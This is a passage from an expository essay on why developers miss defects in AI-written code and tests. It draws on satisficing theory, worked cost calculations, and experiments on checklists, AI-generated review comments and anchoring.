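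Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, although the researchers had predicted that comments would help. Under-specified comments lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and raised average confidence to 4.25 out of five, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54% with under-specified comments and 63% with none, but that difference could be due to chance.

The evidence on comments is weaker than the evidence that people miss incorrect assertions. If under-specified and exact comments were equally useful, a gap in accuracy as large as the one observed would still arise about 4% of the time, and the researchers made several such comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The gap between correct and incorrect assertions was far too large to be explained by chance, although the researchers had not set out to study it.

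An earlier experiment found a smaller gap in the same direction. In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi and Micskei (2017) asked 54 graduate students to judge tests from a conventional tool that records whatever the code currently does. The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that recorded a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two students judged all 15 tests correctly.

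### Why a wrong assertion looks right

One function in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The researchers illustrate the problem with a generated assertion for it. Slightly rewritten, with `ret` standing for the function's answer, the assertion is:

```python
if ret:
    assert any(abs(x - y) < threshold
        for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
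```

If the function returns "true", the assertion checks that the list contains two numbers that are close enough. The last condition, `x != y`, is meant to prevent comparing a number with itself, but it compares the numbers' values instead of their positions in the list. For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly returns "true", because the two entries are zero apart. The assertion skips the pair because the values are equal, finds no other pair and raises an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns "false".

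For this function, 77% of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 18% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, the figures were 92% and 10%. The incorrect assertion there failed when the first list contained a duplicate. A reader who thought only of lists without repeated values would see nothing wrong with either incorrect assertion.

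To learn how people miss such errors, the researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions each. In 31 of the 50 judgments, the developer read the English description or comment first, then used the code to confirm their understanding of it. Many compared the description with the assertion one clause at a time. This works well when a requirement is missing; one developer noticed that nothing checked whether the inputs were integers. It works less well for the close-numbers assertion, because each part of the description has a matching part in the assertion, and the error is inside one of those parts.

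A counterexample such as [2, 2] would prove the assertion wrong, but the developers seldom looked for one unless they already had doubts. They used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 judgments in which they called an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier suspicion. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgments, which included seven of their 11 wrong ones. The study had ten developers and used functions chosen partly for their difficulty, so these counts suggest an explanation but do not prove it.

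The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models. The experiment doesn't measure how often these or current models write wrong assertions, because the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Newer models may make different mistakes, which could be easier or harder to spot. The models' age doesn't change how well people judged the assertions they saw, and a plausible error is just as hard to spot whichever model wrote it.

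The participants could compare the assertion with a correct function, which a developer checking AI-written code may not have. In the discount example, the code and the test both give no discount for ten items, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. The developer would have to go back to the managers' rule to find it.

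## Satisficing: when a developer stops looking

A developer could find the bug in a few minutes by checking the discount function against the managers' rule, but she will do this only if she thinks there may still be something to find. Her tests pass, the AI's review found no problems, and other work is waiting. Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing describes how people come to stop searching at such a point, and a short calculation shows when stopping is a mistake.

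### Simon's model

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed a decision-maker who knows every option, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that nobody had shown that people make such calculations, or even can, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler procedure:

1. Divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all. The dividing line is the aspiration level.
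2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that meets the aspiration level, and stop.

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price and must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer above that price, although a better one might have come later. In another example, a chess player finds a forced checkmate and plays it without checking whether a different move would also force one. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a clearly good move, he could examine fewer than 100 of them.

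The aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. For example, a seller who gets no acceptable offers lowers the price. Simon also described how people consider fewer options when good ones turn up easily and more when they are hard to find.

A developer whose AI model produces working code in seconds might become more demanding, or she might stop looking beyond the first version. Simon thought that some people would mainly make one of these adjustments and some the other, so his model does not by itself predict that getting code easily makes developers careless.

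Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", a year later, in a 1956 paper with a mathematical model of foraging (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*). Researchers have since found people behaving much as he described. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of this work. In one study, virtually all the used-car dealers in an online market started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold.

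### Two searches and what counts as good enough

A developer with a piece of AI-written code can look for a better version of it or for faults in it. When she looks for a better version, she considers different programs and stops at the first one that is good enough to use. Fixation, the failure to consider different solutions at all, can prevent this search from starting. When she looks for faults, she keeps reading, running or testing the same program until she is confident enough that it is right.

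Reverdy and colleagues make a similar distinction for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler needs one threshold for how much a machine should pay on average and another for how sure to be that it pays that much. An AI reviewer's approval doesn't change the program, but it can raise the developer's confidence past her threshold.

Unlike a house seller, who can see how much an offer is worth, a developer can't see directly whether code is correct, so she needs a substitute she can observe. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon described how people replace abstract goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can measure. In the discount example, the goal is code that does what the managers want, and the subgoal is three passing tests.

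Some common substitutes are weak. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the scientists who described their checks mentioned running the code and seeing that it produced no errors. Only 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. The discount function would pass the most common check because it runs without errors, even though it returns the wrong number.

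The developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported higher standards. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared the output with the requirements, a check that would expose the discount bug, 56% inspected the diff, and 12% relied on another AI tool. Both sets of figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how carefully developers check.

### When another look is worth its cost

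Let r be the chance that a defect remains, d the chance that the next look finds it if it is there, L the cost if it escapes, and c the cost of the look. Another look is worthwhile as long as

r × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that the look prevents. In 1961 the economist George Stigler made famous the general principle that a searcher should continue until the cost of further search equals its return. Simon had already used similar reasoning in an appendix to his 1955 paper to work out the best price at which to accept an offer for the house.

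Suppose a look costs $50 of the developer's time and has a 0.5 chance of finding a defect, and an escaped defect costs $2,000. In an earlier example, an AI reviewer with a 40% catch rate left 14.3% of approved changes defective. At that risk, the look is worth 0.143 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $143. But a developer who believes the reviewer catches about 93% of defects estimates the remaining risk at about 2%. She values the look at $20, less than its $50 cost, so she merges the change without looking. The table uses the same defect rate and false-alarm rate as the earlier example.

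| Reviewer's catch rate | Risk left after approval | Value of a look | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.3% | $143 | Yes |
| 80% | 5.3% | $53 | Barely |
| About 93% | About 2% | $20 | No |

If the true risk is 14.3% and the first look finds nothing, the risk falls to 7.7%. A second look with the same chance of success is then worth $77. If that finds nothing either, the risk is 4%, a third look is worth only $40, and she should stop. Even a perfectly informed developer would therefore merge some changes knowing that one in 25 of them is defective. Merging straight after the AI's approval costs about $118 more per change, on average, than following this policy. (This assumes that a change has at most one defect and that fixing it before the merge costs nothing.)

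The developer's error is in her estimate of the risk. Stopping at "good enough" is sensible if that estimate is right, and even someone who calculated the best policy every time would merge at once if they believed the risk was 2%. Telling her the reviewer's real catch rate would give her a reason to check the code again, which telling her to be more thorough would not.

Research on chess offers some support for this account. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) built a model in which people satisfice but misjudge complex options. Their model fitted hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players better than models in which players choose the best option they perceive. Reviewing code also involves judging complex things, though Salant and Spenkuch did not study it.

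A developer may stop looking early even when she estimates the risk correctly. If she would personally bear less than $700 of the $2,000, merging at once is in her own interest. The students in Skitka's flight experiment missed events even though they underestimated their aid. They seem to have lapsed in attention rather than decided that looking was not worth the effort.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without evaluating it.

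### Why the risk can look smaller than it is

Tidy, readable code may be one reason developers stop looking. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, notes that programmers working by hand have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that already passes its tests does not have to, and may mistake code that is easy to read for code they understand. Spinellis also cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand mechanisms far better than they do. Students in the original experiment showed it when they tried to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

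Spinellis argues from general psychology, but Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

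The result shows how much people depend on a visible sign of failure, but it does not show that tidiness misled them, since the passing checks could have reassured them instead. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of 201 developers said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, but this finding is ambiguous in the same way. A tidy style may in itself lower people's estimate of the risk, but this is still a conjecture. It could be tested by showing people the same fault in tidy and untidy code.

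A run of successes can mislead developers more directly. One interviewee described checking the AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This fits Simon's second adjustment, in which people search less when satisfactory options come easily.

A short run of successes is weak evidence that failures are rare. If 14.3% of approved changes are defective, ten in a row will all be sound about 21% of the time. A developer also sees only the defects that surface. If half of them stay hidden while she forms her opinion of the reviewer, she has a 48% chance of seeing ten merges without trouble. In the worked example, a look stops being worth its $50 cost when the risk falls below 5%. To be 95% confident that the risk is that low, she would need 59 consecutive approved changes, all confirmed to be sound.

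A visible failure can make a person cautious again. Another interviewee said that discovering an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it." The interviews did not establish how long such caution lasts, and a defect that goes unnoticed would not prompt it.

Time pressure discourages looking partly by raising the cost of a developer's time. An hour before a deadline, 15 minutes of attention may be worth $150 to the developer instead of $50. Merging without looking would then be reasonable even at a risk of 14.3%, because looking is worth only $143. Pressure may also stop people from making the comparison at all. One interviewee said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The interviews are recollections from a dozen people, four of them undergraduates, so they illustrate how pressure might work but don't show how often it does.

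A look also achieves less when there is more code to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Suppose a change is so large that a $50 look has only a 0.15 chance of finding the defect. At a risk of 14.3%, the look is worth $43, less than it costs, so the developer stops. But a large change has more places for a defect, so the risk probably rises as her reading becomes less useful. Some reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they split large changes into smaller ones, which would make each look more productive.

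Finally, accepting a change takes one click, while verifying it can take longer than the AI took to write it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 at work. The developers said verification took up much of the time they had saved by generating the code. They also paid for AI use by the token, a small unit of text, so asking for another version cost money and took more time. This expense influenced what they accepted.

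In the same survey, 99.1% of respondents said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. One such bug in a career is enough to count, and most programmers could say the same of their colleagues' code, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. More usefully, respondents who reported reading carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, though this is only a correlation between self-reports.

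Checking code takes a lot of time and effort, and a developer who takes that into account is not making a mistake. But it may also lead her to underestimate the risk, because someone who would rather not read code for an hour has a motive to believe that it is fine. This is plausible but also a conjecture. These pressures don't always stop developers from checking. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers often treated AI suggestions as drafts and kept evaluating and changing them.

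### Why satisficing can be the best policy

Defenders of simple rules object to using the stopping formula as the standard because a developer seldom knows the values it requires: the chance that a defect remains, the chance of finding it and the cost of missing it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, argue that calculating the ideal stopping point can demand even more knowledge than choosing among options already known. A person would have to foresee what further search would reveal, what it would cost and what opportunities it would use up. Simon made a similar objection to his own formula for the house seller, who would need almost complete information about future offers.

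Todd and Gigerenzer use a standard puzzle about hiring a secretary to show how well a simple rule can do. An employer sees applicants in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top applicant by passing over the first 37% and then taking the next one who beats everyone so far. This succeeds only 37% of the time, and the employer sees 74% of the applicants on average.

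Suppose instead that anyone in the top tenth would do. With 100 to 1,000 applicants, the employer can look at a dozen, take the next one who beats them all, and have a better than 80% chance of success. Accepting someone good enough, rather than holding out for the best, saves a lot of searching. The rule doesn't suit every situation, though. If the best applicants leave early, the employer may never see anyone better than the first dozen.

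Artinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider research. Satisficing usually does worse than calculating the best choice when people know the options and the probabilities, but it can do better than far more complex methods when they cannot know them. A team using a new AI reviewer does not know the probabilities at first, because it has no idea what the reviewer misses. It can begin to estimate them by recording which approved changes turn out to be defective.

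Satisficing is easiest to justify when attention is scarce, because time spent rereading one change can't be spent on another. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked important work more closely than unimportant work, which is a sensible way to ration attention. But they also relied on their confidence in the AI, and confidence was a poor guide in the experiment that followed.

Simon suggested that people who adjust their aspiration levels with experience might, in the long run, make the same choices as they would through ideal search. But experience can correct a standard only if people discover their mistakes. A house seller who asks too much soon finds out, because nobody buys. A developer whose standard is too low may learn nothing for months, since the defects she merges are the ones that neither she nor the AI noticed.

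A developer can avoid this problem by looking again only at changes where a mistake would be expensive, a rule that leaves the AI's catch rate out of the decision. If an escaped defect costs $20,000, a $50 look is worth $200 even at a risk of 2%, so she should look whichever estimate is right. If the defect costs $200, the look is worth only $14 even at a risk of 14.3%, so she should merge. In the example, the right choice depends on the estimate only when an escaped defect costs between $700 and $5,000.

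## Checklists and ready-made review comments

A developer who rechecks a change has to choose where to look and what to look for. A checklist makes part of that choice for her, and so does an AI review with comments already attached to particular lines. Either can lead her to a bug she would have missed, but it can also give her a reason to stop once she has dealt with every item or comment.

### What a checklist does well

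A review checklist is a set of questions that the reviewer answers while reading the code, such as "Does the code handle missing values?" or "Does each comparison treat the boundary value correctly?" The question about boundary values might have caught the bug in the online shop's discount function, which used `items > 10` when the managers wanted `items >= 10`. Any programmer knows the difference between the two symbols but needs a reminder to think about it during the review.

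Checklists help because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* that a reviewer without a list has to remember what to look for while keeping track of what the code does. With a written list, she has less to remember and can give more attention to the code.

A checklist can also spread attention more evenly over a change. Tools such as GitHub show the changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments. This held even after they allowed for how much of each file had changed and whether it contained tests.

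They then asked 106 people to review a five-file change with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. The two files swapped places for 50 of them. In one bug, much like the shop's, a comparison in the code wrongly denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. Of the people who saw that file first, 61% found the bug, compared with 36% of those who saw it last. The other bug made the program apply two shipping rates instead of one. Position made less difference there (52% against 43%), and the gap could be due to chance. Most participants thought that position hadn't affected them, although the first file stayed on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for only 6.1.

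*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for lasting effects of file order in the history of 330,343 pull requests. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files that had come first in a pull request and 61.5% of those in 30th place. Only very large pull requests have a 30th file, so part of this small rise may come from their size. Files that had received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Many comments are therefore poor evidence that a file is safe, though commenting may still help, since troublesome files probably attract more comments.

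Rearranging the files may not be enough to fix the problem. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli) tested 50 participants and found no substantial evidence that the order of a change affected how well they reviewed it. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which some developers read the changed tests before the code. These developers found more defects in the tests and as many in the code, but they noticed fewer maintainability problems in the code. Reading the tests first seems to have shifted some of their attention from maintainability to defects in the tests.

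### How a list can replace judgement

Suppose the shop's developer has a checklist of ten questions. Without it, she would have to decide for herself when she had looked hard enough, but the list gives her an obvious place to stop. In Simon's terms, completing the list has become her aspiration level. Once she has ticked off the tenth question, nothing prompts her to look for other problems, even though whoever wrote the list may never have meant it to cover everything that could go wrong.

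Checklists usually reflect defects a team has already found, so reviewers may miss whole classes of defects that are new to the team, as Akinola and Osofisan (2009) point out in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*. A checklist based on human programmers' mistakes may therefore suit AI-written code less well, if models make different ones.

A reviewer can also tick a box without making the check. The psychologist Jon Krosnick described a similar problem in questionnaires in 1991. To answer carefully, a person has to interpret the question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and choose the answer that fits. Some people do all of this half-heartedly and take the first answer that seems acceptable, which Krosnick called weak satisficing. In strong satisficing, they skip the recall and judgement and pick an answer that looks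 reasonable, for example by giving every item in a long series the same rating. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when a question is hard, and less when they are able and motivated.

Code reviewers could behave the same way. Suppose one checklist item is "Does the code handle errors correctly?" A careful reviewer finds each operation that could fail and works out what would happen next. A hurried reviewer ticks the box after noticing some error handling, and a bored one ticks every box on the list. Their completed lists look identical, so a manager can't tell from them how carefully each reviewer checked the code. Applying Krosnick's account to code review is an inference, though, because he studied surveys. A professional reviewer has stronger reasons to take care than someone answering a stranger's questionnaire.

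### Experiments with checklists for code

Akinola and Osofisan gave 20 final-year computer science students in Nigeria a 156-line Java program with 18 planted errors. Ten students used a checklist and ten read the code however they liked. The students without the checklist found 43% of the errors, and those with it found 35%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.267). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 27% of the time.

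That conclusion rests on a weak test. Akinola and Osofisan grouped the students into imaginary teams of one to four people and compared four team averages with four others. They also printed all 20 students' scores, which give clearer evidence. The free readers averaged 46% and the checklist users 33%, and a standard t-test on the individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.005.

The free readers also worked longer, averaging 59 minutes compared with 42. Both groups found between eight and nine errors an hour, so the checklist users found errors just as quickly but finished sooner, as one would expect if they stopped at the end of the list. However, the experiment had only ten students in each group and used one small program, and the difference in time was borderline statistically significant.

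In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. The researchers wrote a 160-line change for registering a website's users and put two security holes in it. If a database operation failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave some participants no special instructions, asked others to look for security problems, and gave the rest both that request and a checklist.

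| What the participants received | Participants | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Request to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Request and a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request made a large difference, and neither checklist clearly added to it. Even with the tailored list, which contained only relevant items and covered both holes, more than half of the participants did not notice the leak. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points, but the checklists clearly mattered much less than the request.

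The participants' explanations suggest why. One had overlooked the log until the checklist reminded them to go back and check it. Another missed the MD5 problem despite having a checklist, and explained, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." Asking whether a method is secure helps only reviewers who know the answer or look it up.

Both holes were on both lists, and the change contained no other planted bugs. The experiment therefore can't show whether a checklist makes people overlook problems that aren't on it, or whether asking people to look for security problems distracts them from ordinary bugs such as the shop's.

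Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested checklists for ordinary bugs. They analysed reviews by 67 professional developers from an Indian outsourcing company, most of whom did not regularly review code. Each developer reviewed three changes to a text editor, with 22 defects in total. Some had no guidance, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided checklist that took them through the same items for each part of the code and required a tick before they could continue.

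The developers found 7.0% of the defects without guidance, 9.7% with the plain checklist and 7.3% with the guided checklist. Those differences could easily be due to chance. The guided reviews took 82 minutes on average, compared with just over 50 minutes for the others.

The developers with the guided version of the checklist had to tick items relevant to all 22 defects, yet they missed about 93% of them. They may have checked carefully but failed to recognise the defects, since most of the developers had little experience of reviewing. Whatever the reason, their ticks were almost no evidence that the code was correct.

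In these results, checklists may have helped in particular situations. On the smallest change, developers found 20% of the defects with the guided checklist and 7% without guidance. On the hardest change, those with the plain checklist found 4.0%, against 1.2% without guidance, and reported less mental strain. These were the most favourable of many comparisons, so they need confirmation. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simpler ones, which doesn't fit the result for the smallest change.

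Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided checklist "limits the individual approach" in complex tasks. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good and found that they worked opportunistically, changing how they read as they came to understand the code. A fixed sequence of questions would get in the way of that, so the criticism is plausible.

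### Electronic checklists in the cockpit

Aviation has relied on checklists for far longer than software teams have, and pilots need them because nobody can remember every procedure. But investigators have cited checklist misuse as a factor in several accidents. One response was to build electronic checklists that track skipped items.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) used a flight simulation involving an engine shutdown to compare two electronic checklists with the traditional paper one, and crews who performed steps from memory with crews who worked from the list. They concluded that making a procedure more automatic discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. An electronic list could do this by encouraging a crew to rely on what the list showed about the aircraft instead of checking the aircraft's systems. Performing the steps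 from memory could have the same effect, so simply taking the list away would not solve the problem.

An agent's summary of a pull request is much like an electronic checklist. Items such as "all tests passing" and "review comments resolved" reach the developer already ticked. In the free-delivery example, every item was accurate, but none concerned vouchers.

### An AI review as a completed list

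A checklist leaves the reviewer to find the problems, while an AI review lists them in comments on the lines concerned. The reviewer then has to decide whether each comment is right. Lines without comments are much harder to interpret, because the model may have examined them and found nothing wrong, or it may have missed something.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how such a list affects the person who receives it. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. The developers reviewed six small programs, each of which had a Java and a Python version. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the twelve versions, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. They compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

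- The developer reviewed the program alone.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, which was then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add others.
- The developer started from a complete review that covered every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and used ChatGPT to reword it, but they told the developers that it was automatic.

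| Result | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually all |
| Distinct lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of five, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points. Most of the points may have been valid, so this is not over-reliance in itself, but many were minor. Two other developers rated the problems from one (optional to fix) to three (serious enough to block approval). The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra ones that developers found alone averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra ones averaged 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16, but suggested that a method with sound logic "might benefit from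 comments."

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, which is about how well they did alone, they would have found roughly 71%, but they found 50%. They may have stopped looking for problems that GPT-4 had not listed. Or GPT-4 may have listed mainly problems they would have found anyway, so that its list added little however hard they looked.

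The locations of their comments help to separate these explanations. A typical review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it. But developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to stay with the lines it had marked, while those working alone commented on different lines from one another. As a group, the developers with GPT-4's review covered 23% fewer distinct lines. In one Java program, three developers working alone raised eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such problems for three developers with GPT-4's review.

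This is limited evidence that the list narrowed where people looked. Tufano and colleagues did not report a significance test for the difference in distinct lines. GPT-4 also led people to places they might not have noticed, since 181 of the 371 lines received no comments in either of the other conditions. The developers also went beyond its list, adding nearly five problems of their own on average.

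The narrowing would matter most to a team that relies on several reviewers. If they all start from the same AI review, they may be more likely to miss the same bugs, so each extra reviewer would catch fewer new ones.

The AI reviews did not save time either. Developers took longer on average with them, although the differences could be due to chance. They took as long with the complete review as with GPT-4's, which suggests that they read and checked the comments rather than just accepting them. This fits the LeadDev survey, in which most respondents said that a human verifies what an AI review tool flags.

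Confidence hardly differed between the conditions, so this experiment does not support the idea that an AI reviewer's approval might reassure developers and stop them from looking further. It does not rule the idea out either, because most of the AI reviews listed problems and did not simply approve the code.

Tufano and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect real effects. In their statistical model, GPT-4's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error ranges from halving those odds to doubling them. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and the researchers used a one-sentence prompt. The finding that it didn't help detect serious problems therefore may not hold for current AI reviewers.

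### When a comment works as a reminder

Spadini and colleagues found little sign that comments narrow a review, though they had expected them to. They asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes, each containing three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. Some developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers counted how many people found the other two bugs.

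In one change, the comment was about a missing value that would crash the program. Reviewers often ignore this type of bug because they expect another part of the program to prevent it. In the other change, the comment was about an unusual input that produced a wrong answer, a type of bug reviewers normally look for.

| Subject of the comment | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
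|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing value | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Unusual input | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Unusual input | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about a missing value helped reviewers find a bug that they would otherwise have ignored. The other differences could all be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments are helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs, so teams have no reason to hide the comments.

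The evidence that the reminder helped is stronger than the evidence that it did no harm. In both code changes, people who saw a comment were somewhat less likely to find the bug of a different type. Across the two changes, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. Chance could easily produce that gap, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a real drop of that size or a considerably larger one.

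Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order is also somewhat reassuring. Of the people who found the membership-discount bug, 50% also found the shipping bug, compared with 44% of those who missed the discount bug. Finding one problem did not make people stop looking for the next, contrary to what a very simple theory of satisficing might predict.

These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Tufano and colleagues, who found that people given an AI review commented, as a group, on fewer distinct lines. Spadini and colleagues did not measure that. Both experiments measured whether people found planted problems, and neither found a significant loss. There is therefore better evidence that ready-made comments change where people look than that they make people miss more bugs.

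An AI review with nine detailed points looks more complete than a single remark from a colleague. If people stop looking for other problems because a review seems complete, longer and more polished reviews should narrow their attention more. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by varying the number of comments and telling some reviewers that the list is incomplete.

### Newer tools and better lists

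More recent research leaves the question of attention largely open. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

Later studies looked at review time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI tool drafted code changes to address reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these drafts, because they felt responsible for checking them. Meta then collapsed the drafts so that reviewers had to click to see them, and the delay disappeared. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study of automated review comments by Cihan and colleagues, developers resolved 73.8% of the comments, but pull requests took longer to close. In both cases, the AI's output gave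 people more to read and check, as it had in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

A more accurate AI reviewer would make narrowed attention less harmful, even if people still concentrated on its comments. Suppose a developer who reads freely finds half of the bugs that the AI missed, and one who concentrates on the AI's comments finds a quarter. The difference in how many bugs they find shrinks as the AI misses fewer.

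| Bugs the AI lists | Total found with free reading | Total found with narrowed reading | Bugs lost to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 9.5 | 9.25 | 0.25 |

If the same developer would find five bugs without AI, narrowing removes most of the weaker AI's benefit but hardly affects the stronger one's. The complete review in Tufano and colleagues' experiment is the extreme case, because it left no planted problems for the developers to miss.

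This calculation treats all bugs as equally serious and equally easy to find. As AI reviewers improve, a growing share of the bugs they miss may be ones that can't be seen in the code, such as the shop's mistake about vouchers. A developer who goes through the AI's comments one by one has little chance of finding that bug, because none of the comments would prompt her to ask the managers what they meant.

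## Accepting the first draft and considering fewer alternatives

A reviewer who finds every bug in a draft has still examined only that draft. Even when the code has no bugs, a developer can fail to consider whether a different design would be better.

### Correct code with a poor design

Suppose the online shop wants to give customers one loyalty point for every dollar they spend. The developer asks a model for the code, and the model keeps a running total for each customer:

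```python
def add_points(customer, dollars):
    customer.points += dollars
```

A similar function subtracts points when a customer uses them. The tests pass, an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, and a colleague who reads every line agrees.

A year later, the managers decide that points should expire twelve months after the customer earned them. One customer has 300 points, but the running total doesn't show when she earned any of them. A different design would have stored a dated entry for each award:

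```python
def add_points(customer, dollars, date):
    customer.point_entries.append((date, dollars))
```

The program would then add up the entries to get the balance and would have the dates an expiry rule needs. The shop may be able to recover the dates from old orders, but that could take days, whereas storing them from the start would have taken minutes.

The running total was not a bug, and it would have been the better design if points never expired, because it is simpler. The mistake was that nobody compared it with another design or asked the managers about their plans. Reading the code line by line would not prompt anyone to do either, because each line works correctly.

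The code reviews that Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft sometimes produced alternative solutions. Kamalı and colleagues note that in the 2000s and early 2010s only people could suggest these, since automated checks could flag a likely crash but not propose a simpler design. Today's models can propose one, but a developer who asks only whether the code is right isn't asking for alternatives.

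### Anchoring and fixation

Seeing a draft first may make other designs harder to think of. One such effect is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or idea one meets. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

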